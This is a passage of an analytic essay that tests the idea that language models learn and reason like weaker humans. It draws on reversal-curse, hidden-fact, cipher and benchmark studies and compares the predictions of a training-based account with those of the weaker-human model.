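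- One group of people would see all the flips in a single sitting, to show how much is lost over ten days.
- Some participants would know from the start that they had to judge the coins' biases, and others would learn this only at the test.
- Another group would have the full list of flips in front of them, and the models would have the same list in their context.
- Some people would have to answer within a few seconds, and some models would be allowed to reason in writing first.

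The test should ask people which bias each coin has and how confident they are. Like the models trained by Treutlein and colleagues, people might give the same answer for both coins but be more confident when it is right. The test should also ask which coin favours tails, without listing the names, because this requires people to recall the codename from the hidden fact.

If each person and each training run gives one judgement, the researchers would need about 60 people and 60 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 90% accuracy. They should report results for everyone who finishes, including those who learn nothing, because they can't tell how weaker humans do if they leave out the weakest learners.

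## Do these results refute the weaker-human model?

These results refute any strict form of the learning version, because a model can learn a sentence perfectly and still be unable to use it in a way that comes easily to people. The ability version also fails as a general account of current models, but the main evidence against it is separate from these results: models can prove theorems and still get simple questions wrong. A defender can save parts of both versions, usually by making them predict less.

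### The argument in premises

The argument against the ability version runs as follows:

1. If a model is like a weaker human, it finds tasks easier when people find them easier, and it lacks the abilities that people lack.
2. Current models fail at some tasks that nearly everyone finds easy, and succeed at some that nearly everyone finds impossible.
3. No single level of ability can explain both results.
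4. Therefore, current models are not like weaker humans in what they can do.

The argument against the learning version is different:

1. If a model learns as a weaker human would, it picks up at least some of what an ordinary reader picks up from a text, and nothing that a careful reader would miss.
2. Ordinary readers who have learned "A is B" can usually answer a question that starts from B.
3. Models that have learned "A is B" thoroughly often show no trace of it when a question starts from B.
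4. Therefore, models do not learn as a weaker human would.

The word "thoroughly" matters because a poor student might miss the reversal after barely learning the sentence. Poor learning can't explain the chess experiment, though. The fine-tuned models judged the practised sentences perfectly, slightly better than the people did, but were at chance on the reversed ones. A learner weak enough to miss every reversal should have struggled with the original sentences too.

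This argument doesn't depend on the hidden-city experiment. If careful readers could not identify a city from scattered distances, that would contradict the other half of the first premise, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can.

### A different shape of ability

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that model abilities probably have a different "shape" from human ones, meaning that they work differently internally and produce different patterns of success and failure, even when the average scores match. For example, GPT-4 was much less accurate at a counting task when the answer was a number rare in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. But Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching materials in its context, whereas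 a person might need several weeks to learn to do this.

The counting example is better evidence against the weaker-human model than the translation example. A person would find 83 things slightly easier to count than 100, and being better or worse at counting overall wouldn't reverse that order. The translation example mainly shows speed, so a defender could compare the language model to someone who reads very fast.

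The thesis is compatible with ranking models by ability, provided that tasks are ordered by how difficult they are for models rather than for people. Anwar and colleagues suggest that one could find such an ordering by testing many models and using factor analysis, a statistical method from psychology, to look for the underlying abilities that explain their scores. The thesis does rule out the assumption that whatever is difficult for people is difficult for models, which Dreyfuss and Raux call Human Projection.

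### Predicting from the training task

We can ask what problem a system developed to solve instead of imagining a person. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) do this for language models in *Embers of autoregression*. The models' main training task is to predict the next word of internet text. The paper compares the effects of this training to human back pain, which biologists have linked to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. It predicts from the training task that a model should be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, when the question is likely text, and when the task is common online. Tests of five models on 11 tasks found all three effects. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

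| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is unlikely |
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is unlikely |
| Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% when the sentence is likely | 11% when it is unlikely |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variety | 23% for a rare one |

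A simplified calculation shows how the likelihood of the answer can matter even when a task has only one right answer. Suppose a model weighs the right answer against one wrong answer, so that

odds of the right answer = (support from the question) × (probability of the right answer as text / probability of the wrong one).

If the question favours the right answer by 20 to 1, and the right answer is also 100 times more likely as text, the odds in its favour are 2,000 to 1. If it is 100 times less likely as text, the odds fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

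People would probably also find a sensible sentence easier to decode than a jumble, since they could guess some of the words. But GPT-4 could also do well with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and poorly with one that shifts it by 12, even though the two are about equally hard for a person to decode by hand. The 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common online.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some versions of a task are harder for models, not that models can't do them. Written reasoning can raise accuracy considerably, and their analysis leaves out the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models they tested are also old, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current ones.

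### Is the comparison fair?

People don't study by fine-tuning, so a model might fail because of how researchers taught or tested it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue generally for this kind of caution. They distinguish competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance on a particular test. In their view, researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without the competence behind it, but tend to forget that it can have the competence and still fail, an error they call auxiliary oversight.

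For example, an earlier study had found that people were better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

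Millière and Rathkopf describe three reasons a model can fail a test of an ability it has. The test can require an irrelevant skill, such as stating a judgement about grammar. It can allow too little computation, as when a model must answer at once. Another process in the network can also interfere. In one case, a small network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors until further training removed those answers.

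The reversal tests hold up fairly well against these concerns. Berglund and colleagues compared probabilities directly instead of requiring the model to produce a name, and still found no trace of the reversed link. Written reasoning does help newer models, but perhaps by letting them guess an answer and work forwards from it. Interference is harder to exclude. Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored below chance because it tended to choose names it had learned to produce, and this tendency could hide a weak link in the other direction. A better test would compare the correct name only with others that had appeared in the same position in training.

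The best evidence for the objection is that something like study helps. Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed the celebrity reversal failures by adding model-written rephrasings and reversals to the training data. A model that did this on its own might learn much more like a person. But the learning version still fails as it stands, because researchers had to arrange this step, which people seem to manage without being told to.

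Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't amount to real competence. They judge a method by whether it works flexibly on new cases. By that standard, identifying a hidden city can be a real ability even if nothing in the network resembles a person comparing distances. But this doesn't support the weaker-human model, which requires language models to be like people.

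### Human errors that resemble model errors

People also fail in many of the ways that critics hold against language models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, a bowl of something is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the bowl's contents get warmer or colder. 79% of people correctly answered "colder" when the bowl held coffee, but less than 1% did when it held stew.

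People averaged 71% overall. They tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again later, so inattention can't fully explain their errors. The model that matched people best, Gemma 4 12B, averaged 61%. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. This is close to what the ability version predicts, since the model was somewhat less accurate than people and had trouble with the same kinds of questions.

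The researchers then switched off parts of the network. Switching off the parts most sensitive to the particular objects in a scenario reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the parts most sensitive to the scenario's abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

Stronger models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often make. A person who made few mistakes would also correlate poorly with the human average, because there would be little variation left to compare. The lower resemblance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these models have different strengths and weaknesses from people.

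This study makes it harder to treat any inconsistency as proof that a model is unlike us, but it doesn't show a human equivalent of the reversal curse. Its readers had the scenarios in front of them, whereas the curse affects facts learned earlier. The blog post *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that everyone makes errors, so it is more useful to ask which errors and in what pattern. It gives the reversal curse as an example of a pattern that suggests a different way of storing knowledge.

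### Small abilities and strange ones

GPT-3.5 named the hidden city only 56% of the time, could not define x + 5, and seldom identified both functions in a mixture. A defender of the weaker-human model could say that GPT-3.5 has a weak form of an ordinary ability, like a student who sometimes sees the answer.

But the upside-down pattern requires only that a model do better on the task that people find harder, even if it often fails at that task. The 56% success rate on the city task means odds of about 1.3 to 1, while the 0.1% that GPT-3 scored on one set of reversals means odds of about 1 to 1,000. On the logistic curve, the reversal would be harder than the city task by ln(1,270), or about 7 units. A person would presumably find the reversal much easier. This comparison is only an illustration, because the results came from different models, and the city task used thousands of documents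 while each celebrity fact had 30.

The objection is stronger against the claim that the model did something people can't. Without human results on the same distances, we don't know whether 56% is better or worse than a careful reader would do. The hidden-fact experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the model has abilities people lack.

The errors are also hard to explain as simple weakness. GPT-3.5 did well on x + 883 but not on x + 5. A struggling student's performance varies from day to day, but such a student would not normally find a larger constant easier to learn.

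### Reasoning in context and learning in weights

Evans has suggested that models can reason like humans from facts in the context, but not from facts learned in training. If so, the weaker-human model would still apply to much everyday use, where people paste in a document and ask about it.

Several results fit this division. Models handled reversed facts, warnings that a document was false, and old bird names much more like people when the material was in the prompt than when they had been fine-tuned on it.

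But the division isn't sharp, because models also have trouble with information in their context. GPT-3.5 failed to identify a city from 200 distances in its prompt, and newer models given the chess sentences still did worse than people who had learned them. In the cipher and list-reversal tests by McCoy and colleagues, everything the model had to work on was in the prompt. Reading also always depends on stored knowledge, since a model uses what it learned in training to interpret any document.

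The distinction therefore protects part of the ability version of the weaker-human model, but not the learning version. It is still useful as a warning, because a user who sees a model reason well about a pasted document might expect it to reason equally well about the same document after fine-tuning, and the comparison with humans fails there.

### Human-like characters

A model could also play human-like characters without learning as a person does. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah compare a language model to an author who has learned from pretraining to write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. The researchers think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and preferences to the Assistant, even if attributing them to the underlying network would be a mistake.

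One way to predict the effect of training a model to give answer y to question x is to ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character, which fits the results on insecure code. An analogy is that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting.

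In its simplest form, the idea is that training updates a set of guesses about the character:

odds after training = odds before × (probability of the answers from character 1 / probability from character 2).

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a 19th-century speaker start at one in a million, and that such a speaker is ten times as likely to use each old bird name. Ten independent answers using the old names would multiply the odds by 10¹⁰, raising them to 10,000 to 1. But the same calculation should apply to examples in a prompt, and Berczi and colleagues found almost no change even with 90 of those. Marks and colleagues consider this simple form of the argument somewhat too strong.

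The persona view explains why human comparisons often work for an assistant's manner and attitudes, but it is less useful for what the assistant knows. Marks and colleagues discuss odd mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which they attribute to the limits of the network rather than of the character it writes. Similarly, a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a brilliant chemist who gets it wrong. The reversal curse could have the same explanation. If so, the network's way of learning determines which facts the character can use, and we can't work out which ones by imagining a person.

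The view also risks being unfalsifiable, because a human-like result can be attributed to the character and a strange one to the author's limitations. To test it, someone has to say beforehand which result to expect. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and think that more extensive later training could make it less accurate.

### What "weaker" can mean in late 2026

The best current models are not weaker than people overall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Yet such models can miscount how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

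The exam has 544 questions that most people should find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. They could solve at least one version of every task, so the researchers attribute the gap to a failure to use an ability consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

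Random mistakes could explain much of the drop to 86%. Someone who answers 97% of questions correctly and makes mistakes at random would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. But a single level of ability can't explain why systems that fail some easy questions can also do advanced mathematics.

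A defender could reply that a brilliant mathematician may have poor eyesight. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people. On this view, a model has a separate level of ability for each skill and is weaker than people only in some skills. The remaining prediction is that, within each skill, the model should have the most trouble where people do.

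Some evidence supports that narrower prediction. *FlowBench* (2026) includes spatial questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and about thresholds, such as how many objects are near. The last column of the table gives the odds of success on relation questions divided by the odds on threshold questions.

| | Relations | Thresholds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% | 2.7 |
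| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% | 2.1 |

*FlowBench* interprets the results as showing that people and models have different strengths, because the models' lead in percentage points is largest on thresholds, where people are weakest. But on the logistic curve, GPT-6 Astra's scores are almost exactly what we would expect from a more able person, who has less room to improve on the easier questions. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so this is only suggestive. This fit also supports a stronger-human model, at least for these questions.

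Dividing ability into skills doesn't help if a defender of the weaker-human model can add a new skill after each surprise. Nobody could have predicted from "poor eyesight" that models would beat people at judging which objects are near. Not every weakness is visual, either. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one person's judgement, but "weaker" doesn't describe that combination well either.

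### What each approach predicts

We can combine McCoy and colleagues' work with the explanation of the reversal curse into one rule about training. Training makes a model more likely to produce the words it had to predict after text similar to what preceded them in training, and the model does best with text and tasks that were common in its data. The table compares this rule with the weaker-human model.

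| Test | Result | Weaker-human model | Training-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse an isolated fact learned in training | Almost no success | Wrongly predicts some success | Correctly predicts failure |
| Reverse a fact in the prompt | Almost perfect | Correctly predicts success | No clear prediction |
| Identify a city from distances | 56% correct | Probably predicts failure | No clear prediction |
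| Follow a description without examples | 17% for GPT-3 after 300 wordings | Correctly predicts some success, but not the need for so many wordings | Predicts recall of the description, not action |
| Train on false documents that carry warnings | Model still accepts most of the claims | Wrongly predicts that it will discount them | Correctly predicts that warnings do little |
| Learn old bird names | Some models act as if living in the 19th century | Wrongly predicts no wider change | No clear prediction |
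| Use a rare cipher instead of a common one | Lower accuracy | Wrongly predicts little difference | Correctly predicts lower accuracy |

The weaker-human model usually makes a definite prediction, but that prediction is often wrong when the test depends on what the language model stored during training. The training-based rule is wrong less often, partly because it predicts less. It was also applied to the reversal curse after the result was known, although McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions about probability from the training task before testing them.

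The rule's main weakness is that it describes what training rewards, but many different changes to the weights could earn the same reward. A model could predict distances from City 50337 by memorising them or by linking the codename to Paris, and we can't tell from the rule which will happen. Evans asked alignment researchers about the hidden-fact experiments, and most of their guesses were apparently wrong, even though they knew how models train. A better rule would have to include which changes a particular network learns most easily, and in Gemma's case that depended on whether researchers trained one layer or all of them.
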